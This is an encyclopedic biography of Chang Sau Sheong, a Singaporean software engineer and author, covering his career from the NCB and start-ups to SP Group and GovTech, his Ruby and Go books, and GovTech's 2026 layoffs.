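# Chang Sau Sheong: software engineer, author and GovTech Singapore executive

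## Who is Chang Sau Sheong, and what did he do before 2023?

Chang Sau Sheong is a Singaporean software engineer who has written five programming books and spent most of his career running engineering teams. He is now Chief Technology Officer and a Deputy Chief Executive of the Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech). GovTech Singapore's *Our team* lists his two divisions as Government Digital Products and the Government Technology Office.

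GovTech builds and runs digital services for the Singapore government, such as Singpass, the digital identity residents use to log in to public services. The agency descends from the National Computer Board (NCB), which Singapore set up in 1981 to bring computers into government and develop a local IT industry. The NCB placed its own staff in agencies to run their IT departments and large projects. Chang told Rutkowska, in an interview for *Inside Singapore’s digital transformation*, that the government outsourced heavily to vendors from the 1990s to the early 2010s and lost technical skill as a result. He said it began turning back to in-house expertise in 2014 or 2015. In 2016 the government restructured the NCB's successor, the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), to form GovTech, according to OpenGov Asia's *New Chief Executive appointed for GovTech Singapore*.

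Chang worked for a predecessor of GovTech Singapore near the start of his career and has worked for GovTech since early 2023. Most of the public record of the years in between comes from Chang or his employers.

### Education and the NCB

Chang grew up wanting to be a journalist and studied English literature, but he went into computer engineering. In a 2020 podcast, Tech Lead Journal's *Digital Transformation Journey in SP Digital*, he attributed the switch to "Asian parents". He graduated from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore in 1995. Wristers' *Sau Sheong Chang*, a first-person biography on a Dutch book site, also lists two legal qualifications: a University of Derby master's in commercial law, and a graduate certificate from the National University of Singapore, which he took in international arbitration. It gives no dates for them, but he had finished both by 2010,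 when he described himself in *Cloning Internet Applications with Ruby* as a certified international arbitrator. He doesn't seem to have practised law.

Chang wrote in *My Tech Adventures in the Public Sector* (2024) that he joined the NCB in the late 1990s and spent "a couple of years" on the Civil Service Computerisation Programme, the NCB's original project to computerise government work. He does not give his job title or the exact years.

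One story from the podcast may belong to this period. Chang recalled being part of the Singapore Sports Council, where he and his colleagues built systems for swimming pools and stadiums. When they went back for feedback, they found that the staff had never used the system because they were afraid of breaking the computer. Chang didn't say when this happened, but the NCB sent its people to work inside other agencies, so he may have been there on a posting.

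iTnews Asia's *GovTech gets new Deputy Chief Executive*, a report on his 2023 appointment, lists the telecoms company Singtel among his past employers but gives no job title, dates or product. His own author biographies don't mention Singtel. The report lists Singtel before IDA and Yahoo. If that order is chronological, Singtel could have been his first job, after he graduated and before he joined the NCB, but this is a guess.

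### Start-ups and internet companies

Chang left the NCB to co-found elipva, an e-business software company, where he was chief architect and vice president of product engineering. He says he invented some software, raised money, took the company through the dot-com years and sold it. He hasn't named the buyer, the price or the year.

InternetNews' *Elipva, living systems Asia To Deliver Intelligent E-biz Apps*, a report from the period, covered an alliance between elipva and the Asian arm of a German software firm. Elipva's main product was a portal framework that let a company connect other vendors' software to its own e-business system. Its customers included United Overseas Bank, Great Eastern Life and Prudential Assurance, and it had offices in Malaysia, Hong Kong and China. InternetNews described elipva as a joint venture and subsidiary of Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a large Singapore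 company, and quoted another co-founder, Dennis Lee, the chief technology officer. Chang has called elipva "my own startup", which is fair for a co-founder, but he shared it with at least one other founder and a corporate parent.

He then joined another start-up, which was also sold. He didn't name it on the podcast, but it may be Welcome Real-time, the next employer in his biographies, which sold payment and loyalty-card software to banks. According to the author note for his first book, reproduced in Bookswagon's *Ruby On Rails Web Mashup Projects*, he was director of software development there in 2008, with a team of more than 50 people, and the company was based in France and Singapore. Chang says he spent about ten years in start-ups, a figure that is hard to reach without counting Welcome Real-time.

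His next moves came quickly. By the time his second book appeared in 2010 he had passed through two more companies and started at a third:

- At Yahoo he was director of engineering for Southeast Asia. His team developed and maintained Yahoo's websites and services for the region, and he also ran its network for outside developers there.
- At Garena, an online games platform and publisher that later became Sea Group, he was chief technology officer.
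- At HP he directed the Applied Cloud Computing Lab in HP Labs Singapore. He says he started the Singapore operation, one of seven HP labs worldwide. The work concerned cloud computing and large data sets, mostly with Hadoop, open-source software that spreads data processing across many machines.

After HP, Chang worked at PayPal. The dates are again not given, but it must have been before 2016. He built up a regional team to develop products for Asian markets. A reorganisation then moved him into a global group working on consumer products, where his title was director of global consumer engineering. He jokes that he has been in many companies but held only one job, running engineering teams.

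### SP Group

Chang spent the longest stretch of his career before GovTech, and the one he is proudest of, at SP Group (Singapore Power), which owns and operates the networks that carry electricity and gas to Singapore's homes and businesses. He joined around the start of 2016. By July 2016, *Sau Sheong Chang*, a biography from his publisher Manning, listed him as managing director of digital technology.

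The company he joined had almost no software developers. It bought transformers and switchgear that cost tens of millions of dollars and ran them for 30 or 40 years, and it bought software in much the same way, from vendors whom it then managed. Chang thought this had to change because solar panels and batteries threatened the whole industry. A traditional utility depends on economies of scale, with large power stations supplying consumers through wires. Customers who can generate power on a roof and store it in a battery need those wires less.

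Chang started with the SP Services app, where nobody in the company had much to lose. The app displayed a customer's bill and not much else, and he thought of it as a vanity project that few people inside SP cared about, but it reached every household. His team first added payment, despite worries about fraud and about how customers and the regulator would react. Half-hourly consumption readings, a carbon footprint tracker and controls for charging electric cars came later. He says it became easier to change the utility's existing operations only after this kind of work had earned some trust.

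In SP Digital's *Smart Cities Interview Series* (May 2021), he divided the programme into four levels: building skills by training and hiring, making existing operations more efficient, engaging consumers, and creating new businesses. The group used SP Digital for the last of these. Computer Weekly's *How Singapore’s SP Group is keeping pace with digital transformation* (2019) reported that Chang took over from someone who had run the group's IT and operational technology, and that SP's chief executive then asked him to spin the team off as a subsidiary with its own profit and loss account. Chang has said the spin-off happened three years after he arrived, which would mean about 2019. But the 2018 entry in Singapore International Energy Week's *Wong Kim Yin*, a speaker biography of that chief executive, already includes SP Digital Holdings, so 2018 or earlier is more likely.

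Besides running SP Digital, Chang was responsible for the group's internal computing and its operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. At SP these include the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems of the national electricity and gas networks, which operators use to read sensors and operate equipment remotely. The two sides of the job conflict, because a team selling new software can release a rough version and fix it later, while a mistake in a grid control system can cause a blackout. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*, an official biography, lists him as head of IT, operational technology and digital transformation for more than six years. That is roughly his entire time at SP and leaves little time for his predecessor, so either he took over very early or the figure is rounded up.

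GovInsider's 2021 interview *How Singapore is powering its sustainable energy vision* describes some of the network software. SP Digital had built a digital twin of the electricity network, a software model that takes in data from the real network, to find faults and plan maintenance before equipment failed. It had begun another for the gas network, with pressure sensors at critical points and machine learning to flag unusual readings. The team had first tried to model every piece of equipment, but gave up because this was too difficult and less useful than modelling the whole network.

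Chang has been fairly open about his failures. His team built a tool for the grid that worked technically, but the operators didn't trust it and wouldn't use it, which he called a management failure. He also assumed that electric vehicle chargers were dumb machines and had his engineers develop a gateway device to make them intelligent, but the chargers already contained something similar. "It was arrogance I would say", he told Tech Lead Journal, and SP went back to using the chargers as the manufacturer had built them.

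#### How much did SP change, and how much of it was his doing?

Chang made his largest claim about this period in April 2024, in Global Government Forum's *Why a tech industry veteran joined the civil service*. He said he had transformed a conservative utility "that only ran regulated businesses" into a modern energy company. Regulated businesses here are those, like the power grid, whose prices an official regulator controls. He named electric vehicle charging, district cooling, private smart metering and smart buildings as additions.

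The claim is weakest on district cooling, in which a central plant chills water and pipes it to nearby buildings so that they don't need their own chillers. The 2016 version of Singapore International Energy Week's *Wong Kim Yin* lists SP's chief executive as chairman of Singapore District Cooling and of a telecommunications company, so SP was already more than a grid operator when Chang arrived. By 2018 SP was describing its cooling network, in Singapore International Energy Week's *SIEW Digital Presenter*, as the world's largest underground one. In Chang's time the company extended the idea, for instance to Tengah, a new public housing town where it planned to pipe chilled water to individual flats and save about 30 gigawatt-hours a year. In 2021 Chang himself said, more carefully, that SP Digital was "one of the first" unregulated businesses in the group.

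Similar caution applies to the official biography's claim that he was instrumental in turning SP into a "regional energy player", because the 2016 entry also includes two Australian companies.

Chang says SP had no vehicle charging business when he joined, and he put its network at more than 300 charging points by 2021. The Straits Times' *He connects the nation to Singapore's electricity grid*, a 2023 profile of an SP technical officer, lists a nationwide charging network among the group's work, along with renewable generation and smart metering. SP Digital's paying customers included the shipbuilder Sembcorp Marine, which Computer Weekly reported used its products to monitor solar generation and cut energy use. Chang has also named Changi Airport and NTU as customers. The digital twin work continued in some form after he left. GovInsider's *Digital twins and virtual power plants* covers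 a later SP project to model the grid, under a different director.

None of this shows how large the change was. Computer Weekly wrote of new revenue streams but gave no figures, and its source was Chang. Singapore Business Review named him its 2019 executive of the year for utilities, an award he says he hadn't expected to win. It seems safe to say that SP built real businesses and software in these years and that Chang ran much of the software side. It is much harder to tell how much credit for the rest belongs to him rather than to the chief executive who hired him and the people who ran the cooling and charging businesses.

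### The Smart Nation Fellowship and Temasek

While still at SP, Chang became a Smart Nation Fellow in 2017, under a scheme that brings in outside technologists to help GovTech. He advised on Whole-of-Government Application Analytics, a tool that monitors the performance of government websites and digital services in real time. He was still on several GovTech committees in 2020. That year he played down the fellowship, saying GovTech had wanted help with some of its junior people and he had helped. By 2024 he was crediting it with rekindling his interest in public service. Both accounts could be true, but he gave the second after becoming a GovTech executive.

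He left SP in 2022 for Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, where he was Operating Partner, Digital, in the AI strategy and solutions team. O'Reilly's *Sau Sheong Chang*, a biography from that time, gives his title but doesn't describe his work, and neither Chang nor Temasek seems to have described a particular project. When he left after eight months, he wrote that Temasek had the highest density of smart people of any company he had worked for. He joined GovTech in February 2023.

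### Was he new to government?

Chang's accounts of his career before GovTech do not all include his time at the NCB. In April 2024 he told Global Government Forum, "I am new to the civil service", and said he had spent close to 28 years in start-ups and large technology companies before joining. Counting back 28 years from 2023 gives 1995, the year he graduated, which leaves no time for the NCB. Five months later he wrote of a path "back to the public sector" and described his NCB years, noting that not many people knew about them. Around the start of 2025, he told Rutkowska that he had spent his career before GovTech in the private sector.

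The September 2024 account is the most reliable because it is the most specific, names the programme he worked on, and agrees with his LinkedIn post about his appointment, quoted by iTnews Asia, in which he said he was "back in GovTech". The fellowship alone might explain that phrase, but iTnews Asia also names IDA as a past employer, while Chang has only ever mentioned the NCB. IDA succeeded the NCB, so the reporter may have used the later name for the same job, or Chang may have stayed long enough to work under both names.

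The shorter versions look more like simplification than concealment, since he published the fuller story himself. A couple of years in the late 1990s is a small part of a career of nearly three decades, and he might well have felt new when he returned after more than 20 years. But if a job at GovTech counts as the civil service, so did a job at the NCB, and it is wrong to describe him as a private-sector veteran with no government past.

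## What has he written and built as a programmer?

Chang has kept programming in his own time alongside his management jobs. The first three of his five books use Ruby, which Yukihiro Matsumoto designed in the 1990s to be pleasant to read and write. It became popular for building websites. The last two use Go, which Google released in 2009 for writing fast programs, such as web servers, that have to do many things at once.

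| Book | Publisher and date | How it teaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Ruby on Rails Web Mashup Projects* | Packt, 2008 | Seven projects that combine other companies' web services |
| *Cloning Internet Applications with Ruby* | Packt, August 2010 | Working copies of well-known websites |
| *Exploring Everyday Things with R and Ruby* | O'Reilly, July 2012 | Simulations and home experiments |
| *Go Web Programming* | Manning, July 2016 | Web applications built with Go's standard library |
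| *Go Cookbook* | O'Reilly, September 2023 | Short solutions to common tasks |

O'Reilly's page for the third book, *Exploring Everyday Things with R and Ruby*, gives its publication date as July 2012, and O'Reilly was offering the book to reviewers that month. Goodreads gives 1 January 2012, which looks like a placeholder. O'Reilly's page for the fifth book, *Go Cookbook*, gives September 2023, and the German bookseller Schweitzer lists the paperback for 29 September.

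Profiles from before that date list four books by Chang. Some of these profiles are still online, including LoveReading's *Books By Sau Sheong Chang* and O'Reilly's author page from his time at Temasek. Goodreads lists seven books, probably because it counts some translations separately.

### The Ruby books

Chang wrote for programming magazines such as *Java Report* and *Dr. Dobb's Journal* before he tried to write a book. It took him a few years to find a publisher. In "Books that teach Go", a 2021 episode of the podcast *Go Time*, he said O'Reilly, his favourite publisher, had rejected all his early proposals.

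The book that Packt accepted was about mashups, web applications that combine data and services from other sites. Programs reach those services through application programming interfaces (APIs), and Packt (2008) counted nearly 30 APIs in the book. One project maps a company's kiosks, another buys cinema tickets and puts the screening in an online calendar, and another approves and pays employees' expense claims. Each chapter covers one project and explains what the application does and the business behind it before turning to the design and the APIs. The projects get harder as the book goes on. Chang wrote for working programmers, and in the introduction he advised everyone else to review their programming books first.

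A book like this dates quickly, because a project stops working when a company changes or closes the service it depends on. Chang said the book was fairly popular for its time and then faded, and that he earned practically nothing from it.

In his second book, he taught readers to build their own versions of TinyURL, Twitter, Flickr and Facebook. The TinyURL copy, Tinyclone, is the easiest to follow. A URL shortener stores a long web address with a short identifier and returns a short link. When someone opens that link, the program looks up the identifier and redirects the browser to the original address.

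Tinyclone does this in about 200 lines of code, all in one file, using Sinatra, a Ruby framework that needs much less set-up than Rails. Chang first explains the data model, the three kinds of record that the program keeps. The main one is Link, whose identifier is the short URL. He then explains the application flow, or how the program uses those records. He notes that he can inspect the code in detail only because Tinyclone is so small, and that the later clones are too big for this.

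This makes it a good first project, since a reader who finishes the chapter has seen how a whole website works. The 200 lines reproduce what TinyURL does for one visitor, but not what it takes to run it for millions of people.

Chang was burnt out after his second book. O'Reilly then approached him, and he spent ten months writing *Exploring Everyday Things with R and Ruby*. He remembers that time as crazy, but also as some of the most fun he has had writing. The book requires only a basic understanding of programming, and its first two chapters introduce Ruby and R, a language for statistics and charts.

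After that, each chapter investigates a different subject. One uses simulations to work out how many restroom stalls an office needs. O'Reilly's notice to reviewers, *Explore Everyday Things, Decipher Complex Patterns* (2012), gave the example of 70 employees. Others model a market with price controls, analyse the emailing habits of Enron executives and imitate flocks of birds. In the heartbeat chapter, the reader builds a digital stethoscope, then takes a pulse with a video camera by measuring small changes in how red the picture is. The book ends with an artificial society. Chang had probably practised for this, because his public code includes a Ruby copy, from April 2011, of Sugarscape, a well-known simulation of the same kind.

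Reviewers liked the book's idea more than its execution. A review on the Plan Space blog (August 2012) called it fun and compared it to childhood books of science experiments, but found the coverage brief and imperfect, with at least one obvious typo. Rick Wagner, who already used R to find faults in computer logs, wrote in September 2012 that the book made exploring data relatively easy. It averages about 3.6 out of 5 on Goodreads, a respectable score but from only 50 ratings.

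### The Go books

Chang took up Go in 2015 and was still fairly new to it when he wrote his book about the language, which Manning published in July 2016. He writes to learn. He told Go Time that he doesn't really teach and is "literally writing for my future self", who will have forgotten the details. When a publisher asks him to describe the ideal reader, he describes himself. If he can't follow a draft after leaving it for three weeks, he takes that as a sign that he hasn't understood the subject.

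*Go Web Programming*, published by Manning, is for readers who know basic Go and the general idea of web development. Chang says his aim was to teach web programming using only Go's standard library, the code that comes with the language. Without a framework to make many of the decisions, a programmer has to learn what happens when a browser asks a server for a page.

Chang begins with some history of the web and of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate. He thinks a book should explain the reasons for its code. William Kennedy, another Go author and a fellow guest on the podcast, argued that programming books are "all about code" and said he writes every example before any text. Chang replied that a book with nothing but code may as well be a repository. Their views were perhaps not so different, since Kennedy also wanted more material on why engineers make the choices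 they do.

In the second chapter the reader builds a simple internet forum called ChitChat. The following chapters take web applications apart and cover handling requests, displaying pages, storing data and creating web services. The last three are about what a program needs before other people can rely on it:

- The testing chapter covers dependency injection, which means handing a piece of code the things it depends on, such as a database, instead of letting it create them. A test can then hand it a fake database and check the code on its own.
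- The chapter on concurrency is about programs that work on several tasks in overlapping periods of time. Go has built-in support for this, and it is one of the main reasons people choose the language for web servers.
- The deployment chapter covers putting an application on a standalone server, on a hosted platform, or in Docker, which packages a program together with what it needs to run.

Chang's code for the book, listed on pkg.go.dev as *gwp* (2017), also has a folder for an eleventh chapter, "Frameworks Frameworks Everywhere", but the published book has only ten. He seems to have planned a chapter on frameworks and dropped it, which would fit his aim.

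Manning sells the book in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian as well as English. Its sales page quotes praise from programmers at Oracle, Zapier and elsewhere, but publishers choose which quotes to print. A Chinese reader's study notes, in pkg.go.dev's *go_web_programming_sg* (2019), are more informative. The reader found the book much closer to real production work than tutorials that stop at a "hello world" page, but had trouble following the forum chapter because the finished program runs but there are no saved versions of the steps in between. The reader set out to record and share those steps.

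*Go Cookbook* came seven years later. By September 2021 Chang had started publishing short articles on things he did often with Go, such as editing images, because he had to relearn them for every new project. On the same podcast, Kennedy urged people to write narrow books about the standard library instead of general Go books, and Chang more or less agreed. The cookbook appears to be the result, and it includes a chapter on images.

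Its 19 chapters consist of recipes, each with complete code and a discussion of how and why it works. The recipes range from turning a string into a number to finding the shortest path through a graph or setting up a network server. O'Reilly aims the book at newcomers to Go and at experienced developers who want proven code to paste into their own programs. *Books for Learning Go*, a course reading list, includes the book and points students to Chang's blog of Go recipes.

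### A worked example: evolving a line of Shakespeare

Chang's blog posts take much the same approach as his books. In January 2018 he published *A gentle introduction to genetic algorithms*, about programs that search for a solution by imitating natural selection. In it, he uses such a program to produce the line "To be or not to be".

He first works out how long a monkey would take to type the line at random. The line has 18 characters, counting spaces, so a monkey with 26 keys has a 1 in 26¹⁸ chance of typing it correctly, or about 1 in 29 trillion trillion. At one key a second, Chang gets 934,789,136,225,707,600 years. He calls this 934 trillion years, but it is 934 quadrillion, a thousand times longer. He repeated the error in *Genetic Algorithms with Go*, the slides for a January 2019 talk (Chang, 2019). His 26 keys also leave out the space bar, and adding it would roughly double the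 time.

The genetic algorithm goes as follows:

1. The program creates a population of "organisms". Each one is a string of 18 random characters, which Chang calls its DNA.
2. It gives each organism a fitness score, the number of characters that match the target in the right position, divided by 18. A string with 9 correct characters scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.
3. It fills a breeding pool with copies of the organisms. The number of copies is the organism's fitness divided by the best fitness in the population, times 100. If the best string has 6 correct characters, it gets 100 copies, and a string with 3 gets 50.
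4. It picks two parents at random from the pool and makes a child by crossover. It chooses a random cutting point, then takes the characters on one side from one parent and those on the other side from the other. It repeats this until it has a new population of the same size.
5. It goes through each child's characters and occasionally replaces one with a random character. This is mutation, and a setting called the mutation rate controls how often it happens.
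6. It scores the new generation and starts again from the breeding pool, until one organism matches the target exactly.

The program usually finds the line in less than a second. Readers can change the population size and mutation rate. The number of generations varies from run to run because the first population is random.

The program draws from 95 characters, including capitals and punctuation, so about 83% of the first strings don't match the target in any position, and selection gives them no copies in the pool. Crossover can then combine a string that has a good beginning with one that has a good ending. But it can't create a character that no parent has, so Chang also needs mutation. He explains that if "t" is missing from the first population, the program will never produce the target line without mutation. The requirement is actually stricter, since crossover never moves a character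 to a new position, so some organism must have the "t" in the right place.

Chang also says that mutation gets a population out of a local maximum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best. This is true of genetic algorithms in general, but it doesn't apply to this puzzle, where correcting any wrong character raises the score.

The comparison with the monkey is a bit unfair, because the program is given the answer and scores every guess against it, while the monkey gets no feedback. But the program chooses from 95 characters, which makes about 4 × 10³⁵ possible strings, more than ten billion times as many as the monkey faces. Chang credits the example to Daniel Shiffman's book *The Nature of Code*, and he converted some of the book's code into Go.

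He then tries the same method on the *Mona Lisa*. A picture of 67 by 100 pixels takes 26,800 bytes, compared with 18 for the quotation. Fitness is now the distance between the generated picture and the original, so lower is better and zero is a perfect copy. The simple method struggles with this bigger problem. His runs usually started at around 19,000 and took more than 20 minutes to get below 7,500.

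He wrote two more introductions to machine learning that spring. In the first, in March 2018, he built a simple neural network from scratch in Go. A neural network consists of layers of simple units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. He knew that most people wouldn't build one from scratch, and a few weeks later he compared four ready-made toolkits, including TensorFlow and PyTorch.

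In May he wrote a naive Bayes classifier to judge the sentiment of a text. Such a classifier counts how often each word appears in, for example, positive and negative reviews, and uses those frequencies to decide which group a new text probably belongs to. It is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent of the others. His less educational posts included a version of Space Invaders, which he had written in February.

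### Conferences

Chang said on Go Time that he tends to become obsessed with a language and then tell everybody about it. In his Ruby years he was active in a local group, the Singapore Ruby Brigade, and in April 2011 he co-organised RedDotRubyConf. O'Reilly's *About the Author* calls it the first and largest Ruby conference in Southeast Asia, but his biography on Wristers calls it the "largest (and only)" one.

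In February 2017 Chang added the first GopherCon Singapore, planned for 25 and 26 May that year, to the Go project's list of conferences. LoveReading's profile says he has run it since then. Yeo (2019), who was that year's master of ceremonies, independently supports this by naming Chang as conference chairperson, and also mentions a talk Chang gave with a colleague. Yeo describes a paid event with several organisers and volunteers, so Chang did not do the work alone. SP Digital, which he was running at the time, was a gold sponsor.

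GopherCon Singapore was still going in 2026, when it took place on 22 May with Kennedy among the workshop teachers. Its organisers call it the biggest Go conference in Southeast Asia. It isn't clear whether Chang still runs it.

### The code he still writes

Good First Issue's *sausheong repositories*, a listing of Chang's public code on GitHub, shows a total of 180 repositories. Some are copies of other people's software, such as the Cloud9 code editor. His own projects are mostly small and varied, including a driver for a thermal camera, a scanner for Bluetooth devices and a program that makes audiobooks.

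He kept programming after he joined GovTech. In April 2023, two months after he started there, he was working on Bob, a simple question-and-answer program built with LangChain, a toolkit for applications that use language models. By the end of 2024 he had also written a program that turns a short plot idea into a whole story. In November 2025 he updated a tool that generates SGQR codes, Singapore's standard QR codes for payments.

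The most recent of these projects, last updated on 2 June 2026, builds the same AI agent three times, once each with toolkits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other software as it goes. This is a sensible way to compare the toolkits because the task stays the same.

In 2021 Chang told Go Time that using machine learning to generate code was redundant, because code is only how people produce software, and a machine that could produce software directly would not need to write code first. He also said that he was no AI engineer and knew "enough to screw things up".

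## What has he done at GovTech?

Chang says GovTech hired him largely to deal with the government's ageing computer systems. He has since reorganised its product and engineering teams and argued for a different way of working with vendors. In 2026 GovTech began laying off staff who mainly managed vendors' projects. The published accounts don't attribute that decision to Chang personally.

### Appointment and titles

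The February 2023 start date is based on Chang's own account. Around the start of 2025 he told Rutkowska that his two-year anniversary would fall that February. This fits his remark in April 2024 that he had joined "slightly over a year ago".

Chang told Global Government Forum that he joined GovTech because he wanted to contribute to the public good and serve his country near the end of his career. He later wrote that he hadn't originally planned to return to the public sector. When a new government service appears on the news, he enjoys telling his family that he was part of it.

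He started as Deputy Chief Executive for product and engineering. The Singapore Government Directory's *Product Development and Management/Government Digital Services* still listed that title in April 2024. By September 2024 he was also Chief Technology Officer, and KrASIA's *Shaping a digital nation* gave his other title as deputy chief executive (products). KrASIA published that interview in partnership with GovTech, so it is closer to an official statement than to independent reporting.

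It isn't clear when he became CTO. His wording to Rutkowska suggests he held the title from the start, but iTnews Asia didn't mention it when reporting his appointment. The directory doesn't show when he became CTO either, because it leaves out the title even in November 2025, when he certainly held it.

The November 2025 entry in the Singapore Government Directory, *Government Digital Products & Government Technology Office*, lists his newer title, which names his two divisions. GovTech Singapore's leadership page, updated on 19 October 2026 and unchanged as of late November, combines that title with CTO. He also sits on the agency's executive committee, under chief executive Goh Wei Boon.

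### The problem he was hired to solve

Some government systems began decades ago on mainframes, which are large central computers. Agencies have since modernised some of them, but even the newer versions may be 10 to 20 years old. Many depend so heavily on a vendor that updates are difficult and expensive, and some of the machines are becoming obsolete. Chang told Rutkowska that these problems were the original concern when he was hired, and that AI became a big focus only later.

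To illustrate the scale, he supposed that hundreds of agencies each had dozens of systems, making thousands of ageing systems in total. GovTech serves over 60 ministries and agencies, according to *Creating the Capacity for Digital Government* (Chan and Miller, 2023). "Hundreds" may therefore be too high, but dozens of systems at each would still come to more than a thousand. Chang thinks a significant number need modernising, though not all.

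The loss of in-house skill makes this harder. GovTech posts teams to agencies, as the NCB did, and in many agencies these teams run projects by hiring vendors. Chang wrote in 2024 that many of these arrangements last for decades. An agency can choose a new vendor through a public tender when it renews its technology, but the approach stays the same, and over time officials lose any hands-on knowledge of the system. The agency then has few ways to judge whether a vendor's price for a replacement is fair.

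According to Chan and Miller, about 90% of the government's spending on IT operations went to outside vendors around 2010. That year the government formed an experimental digital services team of about seven people to start rebuilding its own skills. They say the team had more than 100 people by the end of 2015, and that by early 2023 about a third of GovTech's roughly 3,600 staff worked on products and core technology. So the rebuilding was already well under way when Chang joined, though by his account it had not yet reached many of the important systems that vendors built and operated.

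### Separating products from skills

Chang told Rutkowska that one of his key changes was to separate building products from building technical capability. He set up a unit for each.

Government Digital Products develops central products that many agencies use, including Singpass, and infrastructure that agencies can use to build their own. The Government Technology Office brings together "practices", groups of specialists in fields such as software engineering, product management, design, data and AI. Chang compares it to a company's CTO office. Its purpose is to keep the government's skills from falling behind the private sector's.

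He hasn't explained the split at length. A likely reason is that product teams usually put deadlines first, so training and common standards suffer unless somebody else is responsible for them.

The government directory supports his account. In April 2024 it listed product managers, data scientists and agile consultants together in one office under him. By November 2025 it listed the two units by name, with heads of practice for product management, design and software engineering. He described both units to Rutkowska around the start of 2025, so the change probably happened during 2024. The units aren't fully separate, since at least one assistant chief executive holds posts in both Government Digital Products and the division that posts teams to agencies.

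### Working with vendors and sharing platforms

Chang wrote that there will never be enough GovTech engineers to meet every need, and proposed that GovTech develop critical systems jointly with vendors. He also suggested "engaging vendors to retain core technical capabilities", but didn't say how such a contract would work.

He told KrASIA in 2024 that GovTech had started closed-door discussions with industry and was piloting simpler compliance and procurement rules for companies that work with the government. He also wanted joint projects to use common tools or commercial software where these existed, to save money and time.

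The common tools work in layers, as Chan and Miller describe them:

1. An agency that wants to run a service in the cloud can use Government on Commercial Cloud. This is a prepared environment inside the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in which GovTech has already dealt with requirements for security, compliance and where data may be stored.
2. The agency's developers then take ready-made parts from the Singapore Government Tech Stack. They can use Singpass to log people in, GovWallet to pay out benefits, and an exchange called APEX to fetch data that another agency holds.
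3. They write only what is particular to their own service.

Chang inherited the cloud programme, which he calls critical and says has effects on a national scale. More than 600 government services were using it by December 2022, two months before he arrived. GovTech had also launched the Tech Stack before his arrival, in 2018.

At GovTech's hackathons, public officers propose ideas and GovTech lends them engineers to build a trial version. Once a project has gone far enough, GovTech hands it back to the officers' agency, which can continue the work itself or hire a vendor. GovTech keeps the products that many agencies need. Handing projects back saves its engineers' time, but an agency without engineers of its own may go straight back to depending on a vendor, though Chang says GovTech supports agencies during the handover.

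### What has changed so far?

Results are harder to find than plans, though the government did put more money into the problem early on. GovInsider's *Cheaper, faster, better* reported that it was raising its technology procurement spending on digital infrastructure from S$1.3 billion in 2023 to S$2.1 billion in 2024, over 60% of that year's technology procurement budget. The money was for cybersecurity and simplifying the government's systems as well as modernising old ones, and the report doesn't give separate figures for each.

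The best figure for progress comes from a July 2026 letter to staff, in which GovTech's chairman, Chng Kai Fong, wrote that more than 50 systems were "undergoing modernisation". This is a substantial programme, but small next to the thousands of ageing systems in Chang's illustration. Chng didn't say how many systems were already finished, and GovTech doesn't seem to have published that number.

Chang had been at GovTech for more than three years by May 2026, when Jasmin Lau, the minister in charge of it, evidently thought there was a lot left to do. In *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall*, Lau (2026) admitted to staff that politicians like her often asked for new products to mention in speeches. She wanted GovTech to "lean a lot harder into the foundational work", such as replacing old systems so that ten agencies no longer have to maintain one each.

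When Global Government Forum asked Chang what he disliked about the civil service, he named the amount of paperwork and the number of processes needed to get a job done. In the same interview, he said *Recoding America*, Jennifer Pahlka's book about her experience of trying to change mindsets in the US government, had inspired him. He has also written that reorganising GovTech takes a great deal of patience.

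### The 2026 restructuring

On 15 July 2026 GovTech announced that it was laying off 93 people in the first of three phases over two years. A second phase followed on 22 October, and the third should come in mid-2027. AsiaOne's *GovTech shake-up to affect up to 9% of workforce* (2026) and AsiaOne's *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second phase of layoffs* (2026) give the figures for each phase:

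| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying | 102 | 106 |
| Retraining, or eligible to retrain | 110 | 106 |
| Laid off | 93 | 38 |
| Total reviewed | 305 | 250 |

GovTech has about 3,900 staff and expects the exercise to affect 7 to 9% of them. "Affect" is vague, but CNA's *GovTech cuts 93 jobs in ‘first phase’ of transition* (2026) took it to mean that about 300 people would lose their jobs. That is probably right, because the first two phases alone reviewed 555 people, or 14% of the workforce. So far 131 have been laid off, so on that reading the third phase could bring roughly 140 to 220 more layoffs.

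#### The government's reasons

GovTech describes the change as a move from project delivery to product ownership. In project delivery, officials specify a system, hire a vendor to build it and supervise the work until it is delivered. In product ownership, a permanent team builds, runs, secures and keeps improving the system. Chng wrote that project delivery works well when the goals are clear in advance, but that services such as Singpass can't be "specified once, handed to a vendor and considered done". GovTech therefore needs fewer project and vendor managers and more engineers, designers and product managers.

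Chng denied that the layoffs were meant to cut costs or were driven by AI, and he expects GovTech to employ more people at the end than it does now. Some evidence supports him. Koh (2026), in *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second wave of layoffs*, counted around 270 open GovTech positions on the day of the second phase, and the effort to rebuild in-house skill began more than a decade before the current AI boom. AI may still have had some influence on the plans. In a speech in May, Lau promised a review of GovTech's structure, then immediately described how profoundly its jobs were changing, with engineers worried that everybody else could now write code.

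Chng rejected the slower option of waiting for people to leave because critical systems would get older with every year of delay. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament in August that GovTech had already tried natural attrition and selective hiring for several years, but the workforce had not changed enough. GovTech had also retrained people, but there were limits to how many it could retrain and how fast.

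#### Criticism

In *GovTech will continue working with vendors amid agency changes*, Leow (2026) described the layoffs as unusually large for the public service. Eight members of parliament filed questions about them. Kenneth Goh asked whether GovTech could have spread the layoffs over a longer period. David Hoe asked how skills gaps could rule out further redeployment while GovTech was still hiring for technical jobs. Andre Low asked how many of the 93 had been interviewed for and offered vacant posts.

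The ministry answered that GovTech first decided which jobs it would need, then assessed each officer's skills, experience and readiness for them. It said GovTech retrained its own people where there was a suitable path before looking outside. But the ministry gave no figure in response to Low's question, perhaps the most important one. The claim that retraining and redeployment came first would be much weaker if few of the 93 had been considered for the vacancies.

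Members also asked about age. The ministry said that people in their 40s made up 42% of those laid off and 42% of everyone reviewed, so they were not over-represented. It didn't make the same comparison for people over 50, who made up about 30% of those laid off, according to Leow.

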